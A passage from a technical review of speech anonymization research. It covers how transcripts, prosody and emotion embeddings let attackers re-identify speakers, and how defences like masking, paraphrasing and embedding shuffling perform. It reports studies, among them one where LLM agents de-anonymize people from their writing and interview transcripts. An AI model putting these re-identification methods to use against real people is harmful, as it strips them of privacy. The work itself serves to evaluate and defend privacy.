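| Units, ECAPA-TDNN, new timing | 42.4% | 20.5% | 8.1% | 3.32 |

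Bakari and colleagues emphasize gains of 6 to 9 percentage points from changing the timing, but those gains are against attackers who don't retrain. Against the semi-informed attacker, the gain is 9 points with one vocoder and only 2 with the other, a difference they don't explain. With the manner embedding, the conventional 2024 attacker did slightly better after the timing changed, with its EER falling from 35.9% to 34.8%.

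The loss of intelligibility is more consistent. Replacing the timing adds about three word errors per hundred words, although estimated naturalness stays the same. Private kNN-VC doubles the word error rate of ordinary nearest-neighbour conversion and sounds much less natural, but it changes more than the timing. Bakari and colleagues didn't measure emotion, so the loss of expression is unknown.

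A retrained attacker still gets an EER of about 20% to 25% when the system replaces timbre and durations and passes on no pitch curve. The units may preserve an accent or a habit of pronunciation, and they certainly preserve the wording.

### Changing the voice or discarding the prosody

Against retrained attackers, the partial defences mostly raise the equal error rate (EER) by a few percentage points each. Removing all paralinguistic cues at once has a much larger effect: BM3, which synthesises speech from text alone, had an average EER nearly 29 points higher than BM2's. One would expect this difference if the cues overlap.

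That makes heavily altered prosody a poor compromise. B3 preserves emotion only slightly better than the T8-1 cascade, gets more words wrong and hides speakers far less well. A developer willing to lose that much expression would do better to discard prosody altogether.

If the listener needs the expression, changing the voice is the only real option, and the amount of speech released per person matters more than small changes to the pitch. Going from one recording to eight on each side lowered the conventional attacker's EER on B3 by 21 points. None of the pitch or duration changes tested here improved protection against a retrained attacker by that much, so an operator may protect speakers best by releasing only one short clip per person.

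## Whether the words alone identify a speaker

An anonymizer can replace a speaker's voice, pitch and timing but keep their exact words, and a cascade keeps almost nothing else. The better an attacker can recognize people from an accurate transcript, the less discarding paralinguistic information can protect them.

### Speaker verification from text

In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) began by calculating a separate EER for each speaker from the official 2024 attacker's results. Two LibriSpeech readers, numbered 1673 and 652, had EERs below 20% whether B3, B4 or B5 had disguised them. These systems work very differently, so whatever gave the two readers away had probably survived all three. Both had read texts on unusual topics, in which certain words kept recurring.

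To test whether words alone identify a speaker, they turned BERT, a language model pretrained on written text, into a speaker verifier. It computes an embedding of 192 numbers from the true transcript of an utterance. They trained it to identify the reader of each passage in the LibriSpeech training set, then compared embeddings of new readers by cosine similarity, as an attacker working from audio would.

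The model received no audio, and its EER averaged 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men. It did about as well as the official attacker, which had an EER of 34.3% on B5's audio.

Some readers were far easier to recognize than average. The EER was 1.6% for reader 1673, whose passages are full of words like "church", "Vatican" and "heretics", and 16.8% for reader 652, who read about meat, salad and casseroles. In the test set, six of the 29 enrolled readers had EERs below 20%, and the lowest was 4.1%. The attack failed on reader 7976, with an EER of 50.1%. Military terms made some of this reader's passages recognizable, but many passages contained none.

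The official attacker doesn't use the words this well. For reader 1673, its EERs were between 11% and 16% on the three disguises, compared with 1.6% from the text. Gaznepoglu and colleagues think BERT's pretraining explains the difference, because it lets the model treat "church" and "Vatican" as related. Training failed without the pretrained weights, and simpler methods based on word counts also failed.

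Gaznepoglu and colleagues also object to averaging EERs over speakers. After B5, one reader had an EER of 73%, so the attacker's scores for this person were worse than random. This reader is no safer than one with an EER of 50%, but raises the average more. If a second reader has an EER of 5%, the two average 39%. They propose counting any EER above 50% as 50%, which lowers the average to 27.5%.

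### Separating the sounds from their durations

A text verifier shows that the words could identify a reader, but an audio attacker might not use them. Tomashenko and colleagues say that the baseline attacker of the Attacker Challenge doesn't exploit similarities in spoken content. Franzreb and colleagues used a larger version with twice as many channels, which apparently does exploit them, since it had a much lower EER on a cascade's output.

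They then tried to work out what the larger network was picking up. They replaced its usual input with a table much like the input of the duration attack on B3, with one column for each speech sound in the recording and one row for each possible sound:

R(i, t) = dₜ if the t-th sound is sound i, and 0 otherwise

Suppose someone says "cat" and the three sounds last 8, 12 and 7 frames. The table has three columns, with an 8 in the row for "k", a 12 in the row for "a" and a 7 in the row for "t". It does not record pitch or timbre. Replacing all three numbers with 1 removes the durations and leaves only the sequence of sounds, which is close to a transcript.

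The next table gives the EERs for all three inputs. The conversations come from EdAcc, a collection of spontaneous English speech in many accents, and the attacker was trained on LibriSpeech in every case.

| Attacker's input | LibriSpeech, original | LibriSpeech, cascade | Conversations, original | Conversations, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbank features | 0.4% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 45.9% |
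| Sounds and durations | 23.7% | 34.5% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Sounds only | 30.4% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.5% |

On the cascade's LibriSpeech output, an attacker given only sounds and durations does as well as one given the full audio features. This suggests that the conventional attacker gets no other useful information from the synthetic voice. Equal averages could still come from different information, but reader 3570 is the easiest to recognize for both attackers, with an EER of 7.9% from the audio features and 10.1% from sounds and durations. This is also the test reader with the 4.1% in the BERT experiment, who reads from *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, a work of social theory from 1899.

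The durations slightly hinder identification on the cascade's LibriSpeech output, where removing them lowers the EER from 34.5% to 32.3%. This makes sense because the synthesizer set them. On the original recordings, removing the durations raises the EER from 23.7% to 30.4%, as expected from the duration attacks on B3. Removing them also raises the EER by 3.5 points on the cascade's conversations, which doesn't fit this pattern. Franzreb and colleagues don't explain this, and with 60 speakers it may be chance.

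How often each sound occurs can help identify a reader, even without the order of the sounds. Franzreb and colleagues counted how often each of 39 sounds occurred in a reader's transcripts and measured how much those frequencies differed from other readers'. The readers with the most unusual frequencies tended to be the easiest to identify. The correlation was 0.59, so this crude measure accounts for about a third of the variation in risk (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

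These results make the attacker comparisons on LibriSpeech harder to interpret, because a stronger network may lower the EER partly by getting better at recognizing books. The 2026 attacker did almost as well on BM3's English audiobooks, where only the text gets through, as on B5's LibriSpeech output. The recordings differ and the cause of BM3's English result is unknown, but much of the speaker information that attacker gets from B5's output could come from the wording.

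### Recognizing the person or the book

One objection is that these attackers have learned to recognize books rather than speakers. Someone reading a book aloud doesn't choose its words, and the attacker's known recordings and the protected recordings can come from the same book. In phone calls, the same speaker may talk about a different topic each time. The conversational results above support the objection, since the EER on the cascade's output is between 45% and 49%.

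A better test is to compare conversations on different topics. In *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023) used the Fisher collection of ten-minute phone calls between strangers on assigned topics. They paired human-made transcripts at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, they did not control the topic. At the middle level, same-speaker pairs had different assigned topics and different-speaker pairs had the same one. At the hardest level, each different-speaker pair came from two people talking to each other. They also deleted the first five utterances of every transcript, because people introduced themselves there and the names helped the models.

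They tested several authorship models, which compare how texts are written. PANgrams counts four-character sequences. SBERT compares meaning, and CISR was designed to compare style regardless of topic. LUAR, trained on comments by a million Reddit users, uses both meaning and style. The table gives the models' EERs before and after further training on pairs of the same difficulty.

| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard | Easy, trained | Middle, trained | Hard, trained |
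|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANgrams | 26.8% | 34.0% | 45.7% | 30.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |
| SBERT | 39.5% | 52.7% | 66.3% | 35.8% | 25.6% | 14.7% |
| CISR | 37.4% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 34.0% | 40.1% | 29.4% |
| LUAR | 27.6% | 34.5% | 45.6% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 18.5% |

Without extra training, the best models do fairly well when the topic helps tell speakers apart, but fall most of the way to chance when it doesn't. SBERT falls below chance because it mistakes two people discussing the same subject for one person. CISR starts out weaker but hardly changes. The drop at the hardest level may also be partly due to people's tendency to adopt each other's way of speaking in conversation.

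SBERT's 14.7% after training comes from a shortcut, so it is less alarming than it looks. At the hardest level, different-speaker pairs shared 20.3% of their nouns and same-speaker pairs only 11.2%, so a model can score well by treating shared nouns as a sign of different people. When Aggazzotti and colleagues tested the same trained model on the easy pairs, its AUC was 0.53. The AUC is the chance that a random same-speaker pair scores higher than a random different-speaker pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

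LUAR's results are better evidence that people have a recognizable way of talking. After training on the easy pairs alone, it had an AUC of 0.82 on the middle level and 0.75 on the hardest. It can't have learned the shortcut from the easy pairs, because same-speaker pairs at that level share slightly more nouns, not fewer. So some of what identifies a speaker in a transcript survives a change of subject, though it is a far weaker cue than the voice.

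Some of the identifying information in a speaker's words may be shared by whole communities. On the cascade's conversational output, Franzreb and colleagues found that the attacker's EER for Irish, American and Jamaican speakers was around 42% when it compared them with everybody, but above 47% when it compared them only with people of the same accent. Their vocabulary seems to reveal where they come from more than their individual identity. Some of these groups may contain as few as three people, so this evidence is weak.

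### Errors in the transcript

An attacker would normally have an automatic transcript, which contains errors. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) repeats the middle-level test on transcripts of the Fisher calls from five speech recognizers. The recognizers got between 14% and 32% of the words wrong, but the authorship models did about as well on their transcripts as on human ones. LUAR's AUC was 0.71 on the human transcripts and 0.74 on those from a recognizer with a 21% error rate.

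One reason is that most mistakes affected filler words, repetitions and spellings such as "um" for "umm", which change little if the recognizer is consistent. Another may be that the errors reflect how the speaker pronounced words. When one speaker said "operas" with an extra syllable, a recognizer wrote "soap all barage", which a human transcriber would have corrected.

The researchers then tried to make the attack fail. They transcribed the English calls with a German recognizer, which got about 90% of the words wrong, and the models still worked. When they replaced every word with "lucubratory", the models still did better than chance because they were using how long each person tends to talk before stopping. Performance fell to chance only when the researchers also cut all utterances to ten words.

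That last cue may partly reflect how the transcripts are divided into utterances. The AUC with identical words fell from about 0.67 to about 0.57 on another version of the same transcripts, which starts a new utterance whenever the listener says "uh-huh". Aggazzotti and colleagues advise against using any of these methods in forensic cases and consider an AUC of about 0.70 more realistic than their best trained result of 0.88. In practice, a cascade can't rely on a poor speech recognizer to hide its speakers' identities.

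### Adding the words to what remains of the voice

An attacker with disguised audio can use both the sound and the words. *VoxATtack* uses one network to compute an embedding from the audio and another, BERT, to compute one from the transcript. It weights each embedding by an estimate of how reliable it is for that utterance. The gain from the words seems modest, at least on B3, where the audio network alone had an EER of 21.4% and the full system reached 19.9%. The words and any other changes together account for that difference of about 1.5 points. The test also used LibriSpeech, whose speakers read from distinctive books.

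Garg and colleagues ran a more realistic test on disguised phone calls, in which the attacker has several utterances on each side. They adapted LUAR to automatic transcripts of Fisher calls and combined it with audio embeddings. In the table, the attacker disguises the known recordings too, but has trained only on undisguised speech.

| Cues | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
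| Audio, one embedding per utterance | 43.8% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Words only | 39.6% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| Audio, all frames pooled together | 37.1% | 28.5% | 22.8% |
| Pooled audio, pitch and timing | 39.0% | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| Pooled audio and words | 37.2% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

An attack using only the words outperforms the simple audio attack, and its advantage grows with the number of utterances. With fifteen utterances of ordinary conversation, its EER was 28.2%. This is lower than BERT's average on audiobooks, although the BERT attack compared only one protected passage at a time. Garg and colleagues did not control for topic in this experiment, but they report similar results when they did. These findings suggest that the problem is not limited to LibriSpeech.

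Most of the improvement reported from combining audio and words comes from better use of the audio. Garg and colleagues report that, with five utterances, the combination lowers the EER from 43.8% to 37.2%, a relative reduction of over 15%. But pooling the audio better, without any words, gives 37.1%. At 15 utterances, adding words to the pooled audio lowers the EER by only 0.2 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the combined system, because its audio network was trained on fewer speakers.

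Words matter more to an attacker who can't run the anonymizer and has to compare original speech with disguised speech. In that case, with 15 utterances, the simple audio attack had an EER of 39.3%, while the words alone gave 26.5%. Disguising the voice changes the transcript little, so the mismatch that makes an audio verifier less accurate hardly affects a comparison of words. Garg and colleagues did not test whether the words would also help an attacker who retrains on disguised calls.

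### Language models and the facts people mention

Authorship researchers control for topic because they want to measure style, but an attacker has no reason to do so. People repeatedly mention their jobs, home towns and illnesses, and these details are about the speaker, unlike the text of an audiobook. A transcript whose style reveals little may still contain enough facts to identify the speaker.

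*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests how well language models can identify people from their words. It uses written online profiles and interview transcripts, not voice data, so its results show what is possible with text but don't measure the risk from any speech system.

The main experiment covered 987 people whose accounts on the discussion site Hacker News linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then used a four-step attack to try to match the accounts to the profiles.

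1. A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model picks the likeliest of these, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen threshold.

With 1,000 candidate accounts, the attack correctly matched 68.3% of targets (its recall), and 90% of the matches it gave were right (its precision). For every 1,000 targets, it would match 683 correctly and about 76 wrongly, and give no answer for the rest. With 89,000 candidates, recall was still 55.2%. An older matching method based on lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, had 0.1% recall at the same precision.

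Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly probably disclose more about themselves than most. Every target also had a matching account among the candidates, which a real attacker couldn't assume. More text also makes matching easier. When they matched film fans across Reddit communities from their opinions of films alone, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. An attacker may therefore find very little to work with in one short phone call but a great deal in a year of calls to a voice assistant.

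The interviews are closer to speech. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of its AI system questioning 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search the transcripts of 33 scientists who had described past research. They checked the results manually and judged that the agent had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, and had given no name for the other 22. They couldn't confirm the matches with certainty. A synthetic voice would not have made the scientists' accounts of their projects any less revealing.

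### Masking or rewriting the words

One response is to protect the words themselves, as *Revisiting Speech Content Privacy* (Williams, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2021) proposes. The paper distinguishes content that an authorized person can recover later from content that is permanently removed.

The simplest method is masking, in which a speech recognizer locates sensitive words in the recording and the system bleeps them out. This protects a name or an account number, but Aloufi and colleagues warn that changing the content can lead to misinterpretation, which is a serious problem for voice commands. For example, a bank can't carry out a transfer if the system has bleeped out the recipient.

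Masking also leaves most of the evidence in place. Lermen and colleagues' attack succeeded even though they had already removed the direct identifiers. Masking doesn't hide style either. Aggazzotti and colleagues masked every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb in the Fisher transcripts, about 60% of the words, and LUAR's AUC on the human transcripts rose by 0.08. The topics in that test were chosen to mislead, so removing them helped the model. In ordinary calls, masking would also remove some useful clues, but small words such as "well" and "I mean" evidently carry a good deal of a speaker's style.

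A more extensive approach is to rewrite the transcript. In their work on long recordings, Aggazzotti and colleagues did this with a language model placed between the recognizer and the synthesizer of a cascade. The model paraphrases the transcript, replaces personal details with invented ones and changes the length of utterances. Some versions rewrite one utterance at a time, and others rewrite about 16 together so that they can merge or drop short ones.

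The attack on the middle-level Fisher pairs used an authorship model related to LUAR. Against the plain cascade, it improved as the number of utterances grew. After paraphrasing, the equal error rate was around chance for every language model tested, and additional utterances helped the attacker much less. Rewriting several utterances together worked better than rewriting them one at a time. Gemma-3-4B performed nearly as well as GPT-5 and is small enough to run locally, which avoids the privacy risk of sending private transcripts to an outside company.

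The attacker in this test compared original transcripts with paraphrased ones but had not been trained on paraphrases. Aggazzotti and colleagues say that an attacker with access to anonymized data might do better, as happens with disguised voices. Such an attacker could paraphrase a large collection of known transcripts with the same model and train on the results.

Rewriting also changes what the person said. Two automatic measures of meaning give identical transcripts a score of 1. On these, GPT-5's paraphrases scored 0.70 and 0.74, and Gemma's scored 0.65 and 0.58. Smaller models that failed to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. GPT-5 also shortened the average utterance from 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5.6. Aggazzotti and colleagues note that sarcasm and particular turns of phrase may disappear. Word error rate counts changed words as mistakes even in a perfect paraphrase,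 so this defence can't compete under rules that require the original words.

A paraphrase may be good enough for a company that wants to know what customers complain about, but a court, a doctor or a linguist needs the actual words. The paraphrasing test also measured only style. A caller who describes a rare job and the lawsuit that ended it may still be easy to identify after a language model has rewritten every sentence, and hiding the caller's identity would mean changing those details.

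## Whether emotion and identity can be separated

Some people want an anonymizer to preserve emotion, while others want it to hide emotion. A company that analyses customer calls wants to know that a caller is angry without learning who the caller is. Someone talking to a smart speaker at home may not mind being recognized, but may want to keep their feelings private.

*Emotionless* (2019) describes an early attempt to hide emotion by converting emotional recordings into neutral-sounding ones. Emotion recognition accuracy fell by 96%, while speaker recognition accuracy changed by only about 0.12%. So a system can hide emotion from one classifier while another can still recognize the speaker. However, the conversion made the speech much harder to transcribe, with an average word error rate of 35%.

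### Why the cues overlap

Emotion changes a voice's pitch, energy, tempo and quality, which also differ from person to person. A tense, loud voice may belong to someone who is angry or to someone who always talks that way. *Evaluation of Speaker Anonymization on Emotional Speech* (Nourtel, Champion et al., 2023) notes that emotion researchers often consider pitch, intensity and rhythm the most important cues to emotion. *Privacy Versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (Cai, Li Xinyuan et al., 2024) points out that much the same features reflect speaking habits that people pick up from those around them.

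Suppose one man's pitch averages 120 Hz and rises to 150 Hz when he is angry, and another man's normal pitch is 150 Hz. A system that hears a single sentence at 150 Hz can't tell from pitch alone whether the speaker is angry. If it has the speaker's other recordings, it can use a conversion that Nourtel and colleagues tested:

log x̂ₜ = μ_y + (σ_y / σ_x)(log xₜ − μ_x)

Here xₜ is the original pitch at frame t, and μ_x and σ_x are the average and spread of the speaker's log pitch over all their recordings. μ_y and σ_y are the same quantities for the pseudo-speaker. If the pseudo-speaker averages 200 Hz with the same spread as the speaker, the angry sentence is converted to 250 Hz, which is 25% above the pseudo-speaker's average. But if the system calculates μ_x from the angry sentence alone, the sentence is converted to about 200 Hz and the rise disappears.

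VoicePrivacy systems must process each utterance independently, so they can't compare its pitch with what is normal for the speaker.

### Emotion scores in the VoicePrivacy Challenge

The 2024 challenge measured emotion on IEMOCAP, using ten actors and four emotions. For each test, the organizers trained a recognizer on original recordings of eight actors and applied it to disguised recordings of another actor. The table gives the unweighted average recall (UAR), where 25% is chance.

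| System | UAR |
|---|---|
| Original speech | 71% |
| T10-1, codec | 65% |
| T9, blended WavLM frames | 61% |
| T10-2, codec | 60.8% |
| B2, shifted resonances | 54% |
| T17, codec with altered prosody | 51.4% |
| T8-5, mixture of cascade and voice conversion | 47% |
| T8-1, cascade | 30.6% |
| T30-2, cascade with pitch features | 29.4% |

Tomashenko and colleagues rate T10-2 as the best compromise between privacy and usefulness in the group with the highest EERs, but DAST later reduced its EER to 7.0%. T10-2 evidently kept the speaker's identity along with the emotion. T9 is a better candidate for separating the two, but neither the Attacker Challenge nor DAST tested it, so its EER of 34.5% comes from the weaker 2024 attacker. T8-5 has the highest UAR, 47%, among the systems that followed the rules and had an EER of at least 40% in 2024. That UAR is an average over recordings that keep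 much of their emotion and recordings sent through the cascade, which keep almost none.

Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that measuring identity on LibriSpeech and emotion on IEMOCAP may bias these comparisons, but say IEMOCAP has too few speakers for a privacy test.

Emotions differ widely in how well they are preserved, which the average does not show. Sadness is the hardest to preserve, and its recognition falls to nearly 0% for T8-1, B3 and several other systems. *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (Gaznepoglu and Peters, 2025) gives the recall for each emotion on three baselines.

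| System | Sad | Neutral | Angry | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 72.6% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| B3 | 0.7% | 41.8% | 66.1% | 41.7% |
| B4 | 11.3% | 46.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% |
| B5 | 5.1% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 36.1% |

A call centre looking for angry customers might find B3's 66% acceptable, but a counselling service looking for distress would find B3 useless. UAR is also a crude measure of a single recording because, as Nguyen, Bäckström and Martin (2026) object in *Analysis of embedding-based emotional preservation metrics for voice conversion models*, it compares only the final labels, not how confident the classifier was. If the probability of "sad" falls from 51% to 49% and "neutral" becomes the more likely label, the recording counts as a complete failure.

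The 2026 multilingual baselines score even lower, but the figures aren't comparable with those from IEMOCAP because Miao and colleagues used a different recognizer and tested on 994 acted recordings in French, Spanish, English and German. The UAR for emotion recognition was 78.90% on original speech, 29.04% for BM2 and 24.84% for BM3. Passing on the prosody helps the attacker a great deal but raises BM2's UAR only four points above BM3's.

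BM1, a third baseline, keeps the original pitch curve but replaces the speaker embedding. Its UAR was 32.40%, and its average EER was 2.37%, lower than the 5.54% for undisguised speech. A system can therefore lose most of the recognizable emotion without hiding the speaker at all.

### Where the emotion is lost

Gaznepoglu and Peters investigated three possible causes of emotion loss. The synthesizer might have learned only a narrow range of expression, since developers usually train it on recordings of people reading aloud. The speaker embedding might carry some of the emotion, which would be lost when the system replaces the embedding. Finally, the features meant to carry the words and prosody might contain too little emotion by the time they reach the synthesizer.

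They analyzed the components of an anonymizer called SSL-SAS, which combines HuBERT features for the words, a pitch curve and an ECAPA-TDNN speaker embedding. They varied the HuBERT layer and the speaker embedding, and retrained the synthesizer for each combination. In the table, "soft-coded" features have gone through an extra step that removes speaker information by pushing them towards a limited set of speech units. The EERs are for a lazy-informed attacker, so a retrained attacker would probably identify speakers more accurately.

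| Speaker embedding | HuBERT features | UAR | Sad recall | EER, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Layer 1 | 64.8% | 50.8% | 10.8% / 2.5% |
| Original | Layer 6 | 59.1% | 31.6% | 5.3% / 3.6% |
| Replaced | Layer 6 | 56.3% | 25.8% | 16.6% / 11.0% |
| Original | Layer 12, soft-coded | 53.5% | 12.9% | 6.9% / 4.9% |
| Replaced | Layer 12, soft-coded | 45.2% | 3.4% | 24.3% / 27.2% |

In the first row, the synthesizer receives features from HuBERT's first layer, which earlier work had found to contain prosody, and produces speech with a UAR only six points below the original. The synthesizer itself therefore accounts for little of the loss of emotion. The choice of features has the largest effect: with a replaced speaker embedding, going from layer 6 to soft-coded layer 12 lowers UAR by 11 points.

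Replacing the speaker embedding lowers performance by about 3 points with layer 6 and 8 points with soft-coded layer 12. The emotion information in the embedding apparently matters more when the other features contain less of it, as expected if the embedding and those features overlap in the emotion information they contain.

Gaznepoglu and Peters conclude that the main cause of the loss is a lack of emotion in the features, followed by the speaker embedding and then the synthesizer. They attribute much of the loss to quantization and soft-coding, but their experiments don't isolate this step because the soft-coded features also come from a deeper layer. They also say speaker embeddings learned together with a synthesizer have an especially large effect. The evidence for this is weak, since replacing ECAPA-TDNN with such an embedding left the UAR almost unchanged at 53.4%, although recall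 for sadness rose from 13% to 29%.

The combination that preserves emotion best uses layer 1 and contains no speaker embedding, but its EERs show that men remain almost as identifiable as they are in the original recordings.

Their results also suggest that some apparent preservation of emotion is an artefact. SSL-SAS, the last row of the table, raised recall for angry clips from 72.8% to 77.7%, but the recognizer also labelled 49% of the sad clips angry. A system that makes speech sound angry regardless of the original emotion will score well on anger without preserving it. Gaznepoglu and Peters attribute this bias to synthesis errors that increase spectral kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a sound's energy is concentrated at certain frequencies.

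That explanation is hard to reconcile with the recognizer's training data, IEMOCAP. In an online supplement, Gaznepoglu and Peters show that angry clips have the lowest median kurtosis in the original IEMOCAP recordings, which they attribute to noise. Higher kurtosis alone should therefore have made the recognizer less likely to label speech as angry. The labels show a clear bias towards anger, but its cause is still uncertain. The supplement also lists 16 test clips in which software detected no speech, several of them just a sigh, a laugh or a whisper. A system that keeps only words loses the emotion that a person can hear in a sigh.

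### The trade-off with privacy

Cai and colleagues compared several ways of disguising the same recordings to see whether methods that give more privacy preserve less emotion. Two were voice converters, and the others were cascades using XTTS, a synthesizer that reads text aloud, copying the voice and speaking style of a short sample called a prompt. The cascades differed in how much of the original speaker's style the prompt contained. The table shows averages over the development and test sets, with the 2024 attacker retrained for each system.

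| System | EER | UAR | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 5.2% | 70.1% | 1.8% |
| Voice conversion with a new speaker embedding | 9.7% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour voice conversion | 15.2% | 49.2% | 3.0% |
| Cascade, prompt from the first converter | 34.7% | 43.0% | 4.2% |
| Cascade, prompt from the nearest-neighbour converter | 44.7% | 37.4% | 4.4% |
| Cascade, random prompt | 47.9% | 33.7% | 4.7% |
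| Cascade, prompt matched by an outside emotion model | 43.6% | 36.9% | 4.4% |
| Cascade, prompt matched by the challenge's emotion models | 45.2% | 52.4% | 4.2% |

In the first six rows, every gain in privacy comes with a loss of emotion. The cause is fairly clear from the cascades, which differ only in the prompt. When the prompt kept the original speaker's style in a converted voice, the output was more expressive, but the attacker also recognized more speakers.

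The last two rows show results for prompts taken from other speakers, which were meant to avoid the trade-off. For each recording, the system draws 5,000 audiobook clips at random, finds the ten whose emotion embeddings are most similar to the original's, and uses one of them as the prompt. With the challenge's own emotion models, this gave a UAR of 52.4% and an EER of 45.2%. Cai and colleagues conclude that a robust emotion recognizer can overcome the trade-off.

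That is too optimistic because the system chose its prompts using the same models that then scored the output, so it may have learned to score well on those models without conveying the emotion to a listener. When an outside emotion model scored the output, the UAR was 36.9%, only three points higher than with a random prompt and no higher than with the nearest-neighbour prompt at a similar EER.

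T25-1, which also borrows the style of a clip with matching emotion, is more encouraging. Tomashenko and colleagues report that its UAR improved when the team switched to a permitted emotion recognizer. The new recognizer had been trained partly on the collection the system borrows clips from, which may have helped.

Information theory suggests that coarse emotion, at least, can be separated from identity. Suppose a cascade passes on the transcript T and a label L for one of four emotions, and picks the new voice without reference to the original speaker. The information about the speaker S in the new speech Y is then limited by

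I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; T) + I(S; L | T) ≤ I(S; T) + 2

because a choice among four labels holds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The actual leak is probably much smaller, since everyone gets angry sometimes. Choosing a prompt by emotion embedding has a looser limit. Picking at random from the ten best of 5,000 clips can reveal up to log₂(5,000/10), or about 9 bits per utterance. A call centre that only wants to flag angry customers could therefore keep a transcript and a one-word label. A listener who wants to hear how the anger builds and fades needs far more information, and the bound then promises much less.

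Other researchers still aim for full separation. In *EASY*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that most anonymizers split speech only into words and speaker, and neglect emotion. Their system separates identity, words and emotion one after another into different subspaces, and constrains identity and emotion independently. This would address the shortage of emotion that Gaznepoglu and Peters found, but the emotion subspace helps only if it doesn't also identify the speaker.

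Cai and colleagues' last experiment shows how difficult it is to separate emotion from identity. They trained a small speaker verifier with one hidden layer on embeddings from emotion models trained on IEMOCAP. On original LibriSpeech test recordings, its EER was 9.9% for women and 5.9% for men. The conventional attacker, which works from the audio itself, had EERs of 8.8% and 0.4%, so the emotion embeddings were nearly as good for women.

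Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that emotion and speaker recognizers rely on similar features. But the speaker information may be left over from wav2vec 2.0, which the emotion models started from. Its embeddings already identify speakers well, and training on emotion labels did not require the models to discard that information. The experiment does show that an embedding from an emotion model can work as a voiceprint.

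### Editing emotion embeddings

A phone could compute an emotion embedding, remove the speaker's traits from it and send the result instead of disguised audio. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019) tried this with gender in *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*. Their models used audio, words or both to rate how excited and how positive a speaker was, each on three levels. They used gradient reversal during training to make the embedding useless to a gender classifier, then trained a new gender classifier on embeddings from other recordings.

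On the audio models for excitement, the removal lowered the new classifier's unweighted average recall for gender from 65–70% to 55–57%, where 50% is chance. Emotion recognition changed by at most three percentage points. The gender classifier used in training had already fallen to chance, so testing with it alone would have missed the remaining 5 to 7 points. Strengthening the gradient reversal didn't always make the new classifier less accurate, and sometimes made it more accurate.

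Jaiswal and Mower Provost also tested whether an attacker could tell that a person's recordings were in the training data. Revealing this would be harmful if the data came from therapy sessions. For the same audio models, removing gender lowered the attacker's UAR from 71–75% to 67–69%, and removing speaker identity lowered it to 58–62%. The method therefore partly protected gender and membership against newly trained attackers. They did not test whether the embeddings could re-identify an individual.

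In *Utility-Preserving Privacy-Enabled Speech Embeddings for Emotion Detection*, Lavania, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize emotion while defeating a speaker classifier. They then tested speaker identification by training a new ensemble of classifiers on the embeddings. They used CREMA-D, which has 91 actors, and 22 speakers from RAVDESS.

| Speaker identification | CREMA-D | RAVDESS |
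|---|---|---|
| Network trained to identify speakers | 68.0% | 98.6% |
| Speaker classifier used in adversarial training | 0.06% | 0% |
| New classifiers trained on the same embeddings | 61% | 80% |

The accuracy in the middle row is far below the roughly 1.1% expected from guessing among 91 people, so it isn't evidence of perfect privacy. A classifier that does much worse than guessing still has information about who is speaking, but has learned to avoid the right answer. A new classifier can learn to identify the speaker from the same information.

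Lavania and colleagues then tried a different method, embedding shuffling. They arranged the embeddings in a table with one row per recording and 512 columns. They kept the M columns that mattered most for emotion and shuffled the values in the others between recordings. They also shuffled any of those M columns that ranked among the M most useful for identifying speakers. M ranged from 75 down to 10.

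Lavania and colleagues retrained both the emotion and speaker classifiers after shuffling. On CREMA-D, the speaker classifier's F-score fell to less than a tenth of its original level. On RAVDESS, it fell by as much as 63%, while the emotion classifier's F-score fell by 10%. Shuffling worked better on both datasets with embeddings from ordinary emotion training than with those from adversarial training. The researchers think adversarial training lets speaker labels leak into the embedding.

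Shuffling has a firmer basis than adversarial training because a value taken from a random recording carries almost no information about the speaker it is reassigned to. Deleting the column would have much the same effect. Any remaining leak must come mainly from the unshuffled columns, which could still identify people in combination. The method held up against retrained classifiers that chose from a list of known speakers. Lavania and colleagues did not test it with a verifier on people outside the training data, the test that revealed the weakness of adversarial training in speech recognition in 2019.

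### Whether hidden emotion stays hidden

A low unweighted average recall (UAR) on disguised speech does not prove that the emotion has been removed, because a classifier retrained on disguised speech may still detect it. Nourtel and colleagues disguised IEMOCAP recordings with the 2020 version of baseline B1 and classified five emotions, where chance is 20%. A classifier trained on original speech had a UAR of 22.0% on the disguised recordings, but retraining it on disguised speech raised this to 37.9%. The UAR for original speech was 44.5%, so the retrained classifier kept nearly three-quarters of the advantage over chance.

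Changing the pitch did not help hide emotion. Matching it to the pseudo-speaker's left the retrained classifier at 37.9%. Also scaling the pitch range by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 gave 38.8%, which is within the margin of error. Nourtel and colleagues suggest that hiding emotion would require changing duration and energy as well.

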